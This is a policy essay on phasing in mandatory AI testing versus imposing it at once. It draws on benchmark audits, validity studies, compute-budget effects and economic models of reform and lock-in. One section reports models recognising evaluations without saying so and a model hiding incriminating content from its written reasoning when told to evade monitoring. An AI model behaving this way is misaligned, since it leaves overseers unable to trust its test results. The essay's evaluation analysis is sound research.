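# Phasing in mandatory AI testing, or imposing it all at once

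## What a testing mandate is and how it can be introduced

A testing mandate is a legal duty to submit an AI system, or the company that develops it, to evaluation, testing or audit, with a penalty for failing to do so. Similar duties have long applied to company accounts, food and consumer goods. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems still face less rigorous outside scrutiny than these do. China, the European Union, South Korea and some American states have begun to legislate.

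Methods for testing AI are immature. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". Eight months later, the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* called it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. When the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency, asked for comments on AI accountability, respondents disagreed over whether independent audits were possible before people had agreed on criteria. In *AI System Evaluations* (2024), the agency nonetheless recommended compulsory audits for high-risk systems.

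A government that acts now may therefore write a faulty test into law. It can apply the whole mandate to everyone it covers on one date (a simultaneous rollout) or introduce it in steps (a staged rollout). One approach may be more likely than the other to expose a faulty test before firms, auditors and regulators have organized their work around it.

### The parts of a mandate

A testing mandate must specify whom it covers, what the test measures, who does the testing, what result counts as a pass and what happens after a failure. What the test measures, who does the testing and the pass mark make up the evaluation method. Legislators can replace this method while keeping the duty to test, or change only the penalty.

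China's rules for chatbots and other generative AI services separate the parts of a mandate. Providers whose services can shape public opinion or mobilise people must file them with the cyberspace authorities. By 28 February 2026 providers had filed 796 services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026). A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), sets out a test method and lists 31 risks, including incitement to subvert state power, age discrimination and breaches of privacy. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The service must also refuse at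 least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample of permissible ones. Providers can use the method in-house, and regulators and outside evaluators can use it as a reference. The authorities may take down public services that have not completed the filing, according to the legal guide Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, usually test their own models first. *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats outside assessment as a way to confirm or supplement that internal testing. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) judges an assessor's independence by whether the developer decides which systems the assessor may examine, which questions the assessor may ask and whether anyone publishes the findings. It also recommends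 that evaluators set the acceptable range of results before they run a test, so that they cannot adjust the pass mark to fit the score.

### Models, companies and deployed systems

"AI audit" can refer to very different kinds of work. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes separate audits of the developer's governance, the model before release, and the applications that other firms build on it.

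Testing a model means giving it tasks or questions and recording what it does. The result is usually a score, which another team can check by repeating the test. But a general model has many uses, and its risks depend partly on where people use it. A model test also doesn't cover theft of the model or what the company does with models it never releases. For reasons like these, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its hardware and decision-making.

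An audit of a company's compliance with its own safety plan relies on documents and interviews. If the plan promises a test for dangerous capabilities before every release, the auditor checks that staff ran the test and that managers saw the result. Such audits are cheap, and their findings stay current for longer because lines of authority change slowly. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) gives both as advantages of governance audits, but adds that these audits cannot establish whether a company's filters, monitoring or protection against theft work. A company can pass one by complying fully with an ineffective plan.

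Assessing a deployed system means examining the product that people use, including its filters, instructions and connected tools, preferably continuously. Mökander and colleagues argue that a one-off or periodic examination is a snapshot that cannot give meaningful assurance about systems whose behaviour changes. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

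Laws differ in whether they require tests of an AI system's outputs or reviews of its developer's procedures. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) calls the first kind of audit narrow and the second broad, and classes the EU AI Act as broad because of its duties on data management, documentation and record-keeping. Faults are easier to find with narrow audits, because a second tester can contradict a score of, say, 93 per cent. A finding that a company followed its procedures is harder to contradict, because it may be true even if the procedures do nothing for safety.

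### Four ways to stage a mandate

A government can stage a mandate along four lines. The examples are invented.

- By firm: developers with more than $10 billion in revenue must pass the test from 2027, and all other developers from 2029.
- By duty: developers publish a safety plan in the first year, test their models in the second and hire an outside auditor in the third.
- By place: one province requires the test in 2027, and the rest of the country follows in 2028.
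- By consequence: a firm that fails must publish its score in the first year, pay a fine in the second and withdraw the product in the third.

Different ways of staging a mandate yield different information. Staging by place lets researchers compare a region that has the test with one that doesn't, although AI services cross provincial borders easily. Staging by firm limits the effects of early mistakes, but a test that the largest developers can handle may later prove too hard for small ones. If a government stages by duty and puts testing last, it learns almost nothing about the test in the early years. Staging by consequence produces results from every firm at once. This is possible because firms can be tested before penalties apply. NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* describes accountability as a chain in which information feeds independent evaluation and evaluation feeds consequences,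 and a legislator can add the consequences later. But firms have little reason to game a test that carries no penalties, so any weakness to gaming may stay hidden until the penalties begin.

Actual laws tend to mix the two approaches, and how staged a rollout is depends on which parts of the mandate arrive together. The EU AI Act applies in phases, but within a phase many firms come under a duty on the same day. Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026) reported that South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in its entirety on 22 January 2026. But the ministry in charge is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life, according to the US International Trade Administration. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes the ministry's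 stated aim of an effect "identical to a regulatory moratorium". The Chinese standard took effect on a single date, 1 November 2025, but its drafters had worked from a technical document of February 2024 and a draft of May 2024.

### Pilots, report-only periods and independent checks

A pilot is a limited trial of an evaluation method, run before a decision on general use. Unlike the first step of a staged rollout, it lets the government drop the method without repealing anything. In a report-only period, firms must report their results but no firm can fail. This requires more of firms than a grace period like South Korea's. If a ministry suspends investigations as well as fines, it spares firms the penalties for failure but also loses one way of learning how the duties work.

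A pilot should above all establish validity, which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) define in *Comparison requires valid measurement* as the extent to which a procedure measures what it purports to measure. This is difficult because lawmakers care about things nobody can measure directly. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) separates a criterion, such as accuracy on textbook questions in linear algebra, from a construct, such as mathematical reasoning, which evaluators can measure only through an agreed definition and indirect indicators. Safety is a construct, so a mandate that requires safety will in practice require a good result on some indicator of it.

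If a service gives acceptable answers to 90 per cent of the questions in a bank, it will usually score within two percentage points of that figure on a random sample of 1,000. (The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or just under one point.) The sample is large enough to estimate the score on the bank, but it cannot show whether the bank resembles what users ask. A test with 10,000 questions of the same sort could not show that either.

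A testing mandate therefore needs an independent check. This is a second measurement, made by someone with no stake in the result, that can show the official test to be wrong. A third-party audit, meaning an examination by an outside body, is an independent check only if the auditor may depart from the official method, because an honest auditor who applies a faulty test correctly will reproduce its error. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", based on the US board that inspects the auditors of listed companies. Such a body can catch careless or compromised auditors, but to catch a bad method it would also have to compare audit results with other evidence, such as accidents, misuse or tests of a different design.

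### How a faulty method becomes entrenched

Entrenchment is when a method stays in use even though people know it is faulty, because replacing it costs too much or too many people depend on it. Compliance spending is the most obvious cause. The Chinese standard calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and question banks, updated monthly. Firms could reuse some of that work under a new method, but they would have to pay for the rest again, and the firms that prepared earliest stand to lose the most.

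Auditors also invest in a method when they train in it. Little of this has happened in AI so far. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) found that the field was fragmented and its efforts largely ad hoc, with some calling for it to become a profession. Accreditation could raise the quality of audits, but it would also create a group of people whose qualifications lose value when the method changes.

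The law can make a testing method even harder to change. In the EU, a firm that follows a harmonised standard, a technical standard with special legal status, is presumed to have met the law, and it would lose that presumption if the authorities withdrew the standard. Contracts have a similar effect. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing, and they expect insurers to price policies on audit data and companies to cite audits in court as evidence of reasonable care. These uses would give audits more force, but a change of method would then disrupt purchasing rules, insurance policies and legal defences at the same time.

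Firms that pass a test gain customers, which Brundage and colleagues count as a benefit of auditing, and a reason to defend the test. If the criteria are weak, the result is what NTIA and others call audit-washing, the use of an undemanding audit to make a system look better than it is. These firms may also have helped write the test. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax, for example, helped draft the Chinese standard. They know the technology, and their participation does not prove that the test is lenient, but they are unlikely to be the first to call it invalid.

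Testing practices can become entrenched before any requirement takes effect. Brundage and colleagues think early norms about access and disclosure shape what later regulation can realistically demand. A pilot can therefore also entrench a testing method, if firms and auditors assume the trial version is final.

### Three conditions for exposing a fault

The question can now be put more exactly. Suppose an evaluation method has a fault that nobody has yet recognised. Is it more likely that the fault will come to light, while correcting it is still practicable, if the mandate arrives in stages or if it arrives all at once? A rollout exposes a fault in this sense only under three conditions:

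1. The fault produces a signal.
2. Someone looks for that signal.
3. Someone can still change the method.

Suppose a hypothetical test measures whether a model will help people write malicious software. The testers make each request once, while real criminals rephrase a request fifty times. Models pass, and no one can detect the error from the scores alone. Evidence of it could emerge if another laboratory tries fifty phrasings, or if police trace an attack to a model that passed. Someone must then compare that evidence with the official scores, which requires access to the scores, some competence and a reason to bother. Finally, a regulator must have the legal power to rewrite the test and be able to withstand objections from everyone who has paid for the old one.

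Since all three conditions must hold, their probabilities multiply:

P(exposed) = P(signal) × P(someone looks, given a signal) × P(change is possible, given both)

A simultaneous rollout covers more firms from the start and backs the test with real penalties, so it should produce signals sooner. It also starts the spending, training and contracting everywhere at once. If, over some fixed period, the probability of a signal is 0.9, the probability that someone looks at it is 0.5 and the probability of changing the method is 0.2, the chance of exposing the fault is 9 per cent. A staged rollout might have only a 0.6 probability of producing a signal but a 0.7 probability of changing the method, which gives 21 per cent if someone is equally likely to look. If the government stages the mandate but gives nobody the job of looking, and the probability that someone looks falls to 0.1, the chance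 drops to about 4 per cent, less than half that of the simultaneous rollout.

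## How faults in AI tests have come to light

Researchers and AI companies have already found serious faults in widely used AI tests. Many of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. No law required developers to pass them, but developers quoted the scores when they released models, and OpenAI used some of them in safety decisions. The cases differ in how long the fault lasted, who noticed it and why they looked.

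### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

SWE-bench Verified tests whether an AI model can repair real software on its own. Its 500 problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model receives a description of a fault and the code as it stood before a human programmer repaired it. Two sets of automated checks, which the model cannot see, then test its changes. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone. The second tests whether the rest of the program still works. The model gets credit only if its code passes every check.

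OpenAI released the test in August 2024 to replace an earlier version that contained some unsolvable problems. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. The test had therefore been carefully inspected before the industry adopted it as a standard measure of coding ability.

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, after 18 months. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. OpenAI selected 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

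The engineers found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems. In 35.5 per cent, the checks required details that were not in the description. For example, the checks for a problem about a tool for drawing diagrams of code required a function named "get_annotation". A programmer who solved the problem but chose another name would fail. In a further 18.8 per cent, the checks covered work that the description left out. For one of these problems, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, but the description covered only one.

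OpenAI chose problems that o3 had difficulty solving, so the 59.4 per cent error rate does not apply to the whole test. It amounts to about 82 flawed problems out of 500, or 16.4 per cent. If the other problems were all sound, a model that solved all of them but none of the flawed ones would have scored 83.6 per cent. The best score was already 80.9 per cent, so the test had little room left to measure further progress.

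The audit also found contamination, meaning that test problems and their answers had entered the models' training data. OpenAI first suspected this when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that it considered almost impossible. The company then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of some problems, and Google's model needed only a problem's reference number. Bad checks lowered scores while memorised answers raised them, so a total score could look plausible despite both faults.

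OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test built by the company Scale AI. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described an audit of 100 randomly chosen problems, done with help from Anthropic's model Claude. Many of the checks barely tested the requested feature. One problem asked for a way to register without an email address, but both of its checks supplied one. Another problem's checks accepted only a wrong answer because they dated from before the project's programmers corrected a mistake. A reader who audited the whole set judged 15 to 24 per cent of the problems unsolvable, reported this to the test's maintainers and got no reply.

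OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. This was four and a half months after the forum post, and the best models' scores had by then risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public problems as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher classed 200 of these as broken, while human engineers, five to a problem, classed 249 that way. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the test was broken. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

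In this second case, the fault was found almost at once, and most of the delay came afterwards. The people who found it first had no authority over the test, and the organisations with influence took months to reach the same view. Motives may also affect which faults are found. Developers lose points when checks are too strict and gain them when checks are too lenient, so they have more reason to look for overly strict ones. A regulator would worry more about lenient checks. The engineers in OpenAI's second audit named lenient checks as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, while the AI agents did so in only 4.1 per cent.

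### A review of 445 benchmarks

A test can score every answer correctly and still measure the wrong thing. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well the designers of language-model benchmarks had guarded against this. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model cut these to 522, and 29 specialists read those and kept 445, published between 2018 and 2024. For each one, a specialist answered 21 questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its designers concluded.

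Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. About 78 per cent defined what they were measuring, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3 per cent, the designers drew all their tasks from easily available data, and in another 27 per cent they drew some of them from it. This can distort results without anyone noticing. For example, if a benchmark reuses questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators, the numbers will be easy to work with by hand, and a high score won't predict how well a model handles harder ones. Only 16 per cent of the papers used statistical tests or gave margins of error when comparing models, and only 53.4 per cent offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

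The reviewers read papers and did not rerun the tests, so some of the benchmarks may be better than their documentation. Most papers had one main reviewer. When two people independently reviewed a sample of 46, their agreement was moderate, at 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without going through a conference. Even so, all 445 papers had passed peer review and almost half contained no argument for validity, so outside experts can approve a test without asking whether it measures what its designers say.

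Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software and other tools, have more parts that can go wrong. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten popular agent benchmarks that found badly constructed tasks in seven. Agents that did nothing passed 38 per cent of one set of airline-booking tasks, a fault anyone could have found in an afternoon by running a program that takes no action. In some tests, a language model plays the customer, and Caban cites another experiment that compared these simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate changed by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulation also made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones.

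### Risks that no benchmark covers

Some faults are gaps in what a set of tests covers. Caban also cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the model capabilities and tendencies relevant to the EU AI Act. Of the questions relevant to the Act, 61.6 per cent concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2 per cent reliable performance. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or developing AI without human help, the abilities most relevant to a loss of human control. A model could therefore do well on every public benchmark without being tested for these abilities. The analysis covered only public benchmarks, and developers test some related behaviour privately.

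Gaps also arise when people describe a narrow test in broad terms. Hollek, Zargham and Kumar (2026), in *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology*, give the example of a claim that a system shows the least bias in clinical patient care, when the testers had mostly examined how it handled electronic medical records. They want evaluators to declare in advance what a test includes and excludes, so that an outsider can work out how much of the subject it covered. A regulator can find such gaps without testing any models, by comparing a list of risks with a list of tests. Filling them is harder, because someone must first devise a valid test for each untested risk.

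### Larger compute budgets

AI agents work through long tasks in many steps. Each step uses tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Testers usually limit how many tokens an agent may use, and this limit affects its score. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated computer networks that took 32 and 7 steps to attack. It found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. This required no particular skill from the person running the model.

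AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the longest tasks that AI models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measuring length by the time a skilled human would need. On AISI's shorter cybersecurity tasks, the estimate for the best models was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The estimated trend among models released over the previous year was also about 60 per cent steeper at the higher limit. If a law required extra safeguards for any model that could complete eight-hour tasks, whether it covered these models would depend on the token limit used in testing.

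More compute does not help on every benchmark. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with compute budgets far above the usual ones. The table shows the average gain from the larger budget on five of those benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
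|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Software tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large averages combine widely different results from individual models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The models could submit up to 999 answers to each task, and half of the runs included feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Whether testers should provide such feedback depends on the risk. Someone breaking into a computer can see whether an attack has worked, but a patient asking for medical advice often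 cannot tell whether the answer is correct.

The effect of a token limit also depends on the model's age. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at relatively small budgets, while later models generally kept improving as the budget grew. A limit that barely lowered older models' scores could therefore become misleading when more capable models arrived, even though the test had not changed.

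### Models that recognise a test

Developers also test how a model behaves, for instance whether it stays within the limits its users have set. Such a test is meant to show how the model would act in ordinary use. If the model detects that it is being tested, its good behaviour may not carry over.

Developers and outside testers read the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and this is mainly how they noticed that models can recognise a test. In October 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on its model Claude Haiku 4.5. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company said the model had shown clear signs of recognising all three scenarios, and that it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations of that kind. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier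 models. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the document that sets out a new model's test results, Anthropic reported that these models did not always say when they were aware of being tested, so a count of such remarks will miss some cases.

OpenAI met the same difficulty in September 2026. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the model's awareness of being tested as a limitation of its alignment results, and a later revision adds that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access to the model, went further, concluding in a passage quoted by Transformer that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence"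 about whether the model is aligned. Astra may really behave better than its predecessor, but these tests cannot show how much of the improvement would remain in ordinary use.

Finding this fault may also become harder. OpenAI reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than the previous model did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Most of this evidence comes from experiments in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. If the trend continues, testers will need other methods, such as studying a model's internal workings. Evidence can also come from outside the tests of behaviour. In a later system card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low", up from "very low", saying that incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

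### Three kinds of fault

The faults in these cases fall into three kinds. This division is an inference from a small number of cases and does not appear in any of the studies.

- **Design faults** are present from the start, and a careful inspection of the test can reveal them.
- **Pressure faults** appear only when many parties with something at stake use the test.
- **Drift faults** arise later, because the models change while the test stays the same.

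| Test | Intended measure | Fault | Who found it and how | Time in use | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Ability to repair real software | Checks failed correct repairs | OpenAI; engineers examined 138 problems | 18 months | Design |
| SWE-bench Verified | Ability to repair real software | Models had seen problems and answers in training | OpenAI; one model questioned three others | 18 months | Pressure |
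| SWE-Bench Pro | Ability to do longer, more realistic coding tasks | About 30 per cent of problems were broken | A forum user audited 100 problems; OpenAI later screened 731 | At least 8 months | Design |
| 445 language-model benchmarks | Many abilities, such as reasoning | Contested definitions, unrepresentative tasks, few statistics | Bean and colleagues; 29 specialists read the papers | About 1 to 7 years | Design |
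| Public benchmarks as a group | Capabilities relevant to the EU AI Act | No questions on loss of control | An analysis cited by Caban; researchers sorted 194,955 questions | Varies | Design |
| Agent tests with a token limit | The hardest tasks a model can do | The limit cut off capable models | AISI; staff repeated tests with larger limits | Varies | Drift |
| Tests of model behaviour | Behaviour in ordinary use | Models recognised the test | Anthropic, OpenAI and Apollo Research; staff read the models' reasoning | Varies | Drift |

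A small pilot can catch design faults. If 30 per cent of a test's problems are broken, a random sample of ten will contain at least one broken problem 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The number of participating firms hardly matters. But the people running the pilot must inspect the test itself and be able to recognise its faults. Three engineers reviewed each SWE-bench Verified problem, and they still missed many faults. Later reviewers knew where to look because a strong model had repeatedly failed certain problems. A pilot should therefore include some capable models, and its staff should examine each failure before attributing it to the model. They should also examine some of the passes, because a lenient check can accept wrong answers.

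A test usually has to be widely used before faults caused by the pressure to pass it come to light. Suppose that each firm has a 2 per cent chance per year of discovering a way to pass a test undeservedly. Even if every such discovery is noticed, a one-year pilot with five firms has only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing the trick (1 − 0.98⁵). With 100 firms, the chance is 87 per cent. Wide use can also damage a test without any cheating. Bean and colleagues point out that when many developers try to improve on one benchmark, they come to favour techniques that suit that benchmark in particular. People running a pilot can anticipate some of these problems. It was predictable, for example, that questions copied from public websites would end up in training data. But a pilot cannot show how strong the effect will be. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so a mandate limited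 to them may never involve enough firms to reveal such faults quickly.

Wide use of a test also does little good if nobody compares results. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. Only one organisation had reported a score for 98.2 per cent of the pairs of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5 per cent in 51.9 per cent of cases. Some of these differences may come from different settings, but outsiders often cannot tell, because 96.5 per cent of the results lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test.

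Most of the tests that showed pressure faults were voluntary, and a developer with a low score lost publicity but kept the right to sell its model. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how much developers would game tests backed by legal penalties. Gaming could be much worse then, since manufacturers in other industries have gamed certification tests, and auditors paid by the firms they inspected have filed false reports.

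Neither a pilot nor wide use will reliably catch drift faults unless someone keeps reviewing the test. A pilot in 2024 could have found a token limit adequate for the models of the time. Wide use in 2026 under the same limit would then have produced hundreds of scores that were all too low, and agreement between testers would have made them look more trustworthy. AISI now runs models at several token limits and checks whether they still solve harder tasks as the limit rises. If they do, the test's limit is too low. Someone has to repeat this check for each new generation of models, so a mandate must fund reviews, and let the regulator act on them, long after the rollout has finished.

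## What economic models say about learning, waiting and lock-in

Economists have long studied governments that must decide how fast to make a large change when they are unsure it will work. Related models deal with people who keep an inferior standard because everyone else uses it, and with states that would rather copy a neighbour's experiment than pay for their own. Most of these models predate AI regulation, but the problems they describe also arise when a government introduces a testing mandate.

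### Keeping the option to turn back

After communism collapsed in Eastern Europe, governments had to free prices, sell state firms and write new commercial laws. Some economists recommended doing everything at once in a "big bang", and others preferred gradual reform. Dewatripont and Roland (1995), in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, modelled a government choosing the speed and order of reforms under two kinds of uncertainty. Nobody knows whether the reforms will benefit the country as a whole (aggregate uncertainty), and individuals do not know how they will fare (individual uncertainty).

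A first, partial reform reduces the uncertainty. If it goes badly, the government can turn back before it has changed very much. Voters who know this are more willing to let the reform begin, whereas under a big bang they must accept the whole risk in advance. The drawback is that the benefits of a good reform arrive later. In a simplified version, where the first step reveals for certain whether the whole reform will work, going gradually is better if

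(chance of failure) × (saving from early reversal) > (chance of success) × (benefits lost through delay).

Suppose a reform has a 40 per cent chance of failing. Reversing it costs 100 if it was imposed all at once and 20 if only the first step was taken. Starting small therefore reduces the expected cost of reversal by 0.4 × 80 = 32. If the reform succeeds, starting small costs 30 in delay, an expected cost of 0.6 × 30 = 18. The expected saving is larger than the expected cost of delay, so the government should start small.

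The order of the steps also matters. Roland (2003) explains in *Transition* that some reforms work properly only in combination, so a country that has carried out the first must either go on to the next or reverse it. People who have gained from the first step will then support a less popular second one to keep their gains. Reformers should therefore begin with the reform most likely to bring good results. This order helps build support, but to find a faulty test early, a government would have to begin with the part of the mandate most likely to fail.

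A gradual start also does not guarantee that a reform will stay easy to reverse. Dewatripont and Roland's *The Design of Reform Packages Under Uncertainty* (1993), an earlier version of the model, describes cases where firms respond to a reform imposed all at once by waiting to see whether it will last. Under gradual reform they may invest sooner, and their investment makes the reform harder to reverse. This is an advantage for someone who wants market reforms to last. In a testing mandate, a first stage with no visible problems could lead firms to invest in the required testing method, which would make it harder to replace.

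Advocates of the big bang often wanted reforms to be irreversible. They thought they knew which economic system worked and wanted to establish it before opponents could regroup. Roland considers this dangerous when the outcome is uncertain, because a country can end up with bad institutions that are hard to remove. The case for irreversibility is weaker still for AI testing, since no country has a proven method that others could copy.

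Gradual reform can also mislead people about whether a policy works. Van Wijnbergen (1991), in *Should Price Reform Proceed Gradually or in a "Big Bang?"*, examined governments that free prices in steps. Traders who expect prices to rise hold back their goods, the shops empty, and the public concludes that the reform has failed. The timetable causes the shortage, and freeing all prices at once would avoid it. If a test applied only to AI models released after a certain date, developers might similarly rush to release models beforehand, and an observer could mistake the surge of untested models for evidence about the test.

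The historical record has not settled the argument. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that countries which reformed early and fast had shorter recessions and higher incomes afterwards. Roland points to China, which reformed step by step and grew for 20 years, and to the large fall in output after governments elsewhere freed prices, which economists had not predicted. But countries did not choose their speed at random. Those with better prospects may have found fast reform easier, in which case comparing fast and slow reformers partly measures their starting conditions.

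### Waiting for others to switch

Dewatripont and Roland treat reversal as a government decision. Other models explain why a change can be difficult even when no government blocks it. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner published two of the best known in 1985 and 1986. Both concern products that are worth more to each user when other people use compatible ones.

In Farrell and Saloner's 1985 model, firms decide whether to leave an old standard for a better one. If they all have the same preferences and know it, they switch, because each can be sure the others will follow. If each is unsure what the others want, they may all wait, even though all would gain from switching. Farrell and Saloner called this "excess inertia".

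*Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) adds an installed base, the people who already use the old standard and can switch only gradually. The first to switch bear most of the burden of the transition because, for a time, few others use a compatible standard.

An invented example with ten audit firms illustrates lock-in. Each firm gains one point a year for every other firm that uses the same test, because clients can then compare results. A new, better test adds four points a year for each firm that uses it. Each firm gets nine points a year if all ten use the old test, and 13 if all ten use the new one. But the first firm to switch drops from nine points to four, and the second and third also lose points when they switch. The fourth is the first to gain immediately, with seven points on the new test instead of six on the old. If no firm will accept the early losses,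 all ten keep using the old test.

A market can change standards too readily as well as too slowly. Once most firms have moved to a new test, those still on the old one are stranded and must follow, even if the old test suited their clients better. Farrell and Saloner called this "excess momentum".

A regulator can remove this obstacle. If it orders all ten firms to change on the same day, each goes from nine points to 13 and nobody has to go first. So even a government that introduced a mandate in stages may do better to replace a faulty test for everyone at once. Retraining and new software would still cost money, and those who must pay for them would still object. No regulator can order firms in every country to switch. A developer that sells in Europe, South Korea and the United States may prefer a test that all three accept to a better test that only one of them recognises.

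### The dispute over QWERTY

Economists use "lock-in" to mean much the same thing as entrenchment does here. Their standard example is the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traced its layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. Sholes rearranged the keys to stop the metal typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s Americans owned only about 5,000 machines with his layout, and rival designs that avoided the jamming were already on sale. One had a row of ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

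David attributes this to touch typing, which came into use in the late 1880s. Its teachers had adapted it to QWERTY from the beginning. Employers bought machines that trained typists could use, and typists learned the layout that employers had bought (technical interrelatedness). Each new user made the system cheaper for the next one (economies of scale). Manufacturers could fit a different keyboard at little cost, but typists could not easily unlearn their skill (quasi-irreversibility), so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists.

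He compares the process to drawing coloured balls from an urn that starts with one red and one blue ball. Whoever draws a ball puts it back with another of the same colour. After one red draw, the chance of red rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and after a second, to 3/4. In the simplest version, the colours settle at some random mixture. If each draw shifts the odds strongly enough, one colour eventually takes over, but nobody can know at the outset which. Small early events therefore have large effects. A regulator who accepts this account should take most care over the first firms and auditors to use a test, because later ones will tend to copy them.

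David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s as evidence that a better keyboard existed. The Navy retrained typists on a layout designed by August Dvorak, and the gain in speed paid for the retraining within ten days of full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed the records of typing experiments and the ergonomic research and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. In three ergonomic studies they cite, Dvorak's advantage was 2.3, 5 and 6.2 per cent. At 5 per cent, a typist who spent 100 hours retraining would need roughly 2,000 hours of typing to recover the time. If so, keeping QWERTY is a reasonable choice. Others had meanwhile repeated the story of Dvorak's superiority as established fact. *Reason* magazine's *Typing Errors* (1996) gives the example of Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who compared the company's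 loss of market share to the fate of the Dvorak keyboard.

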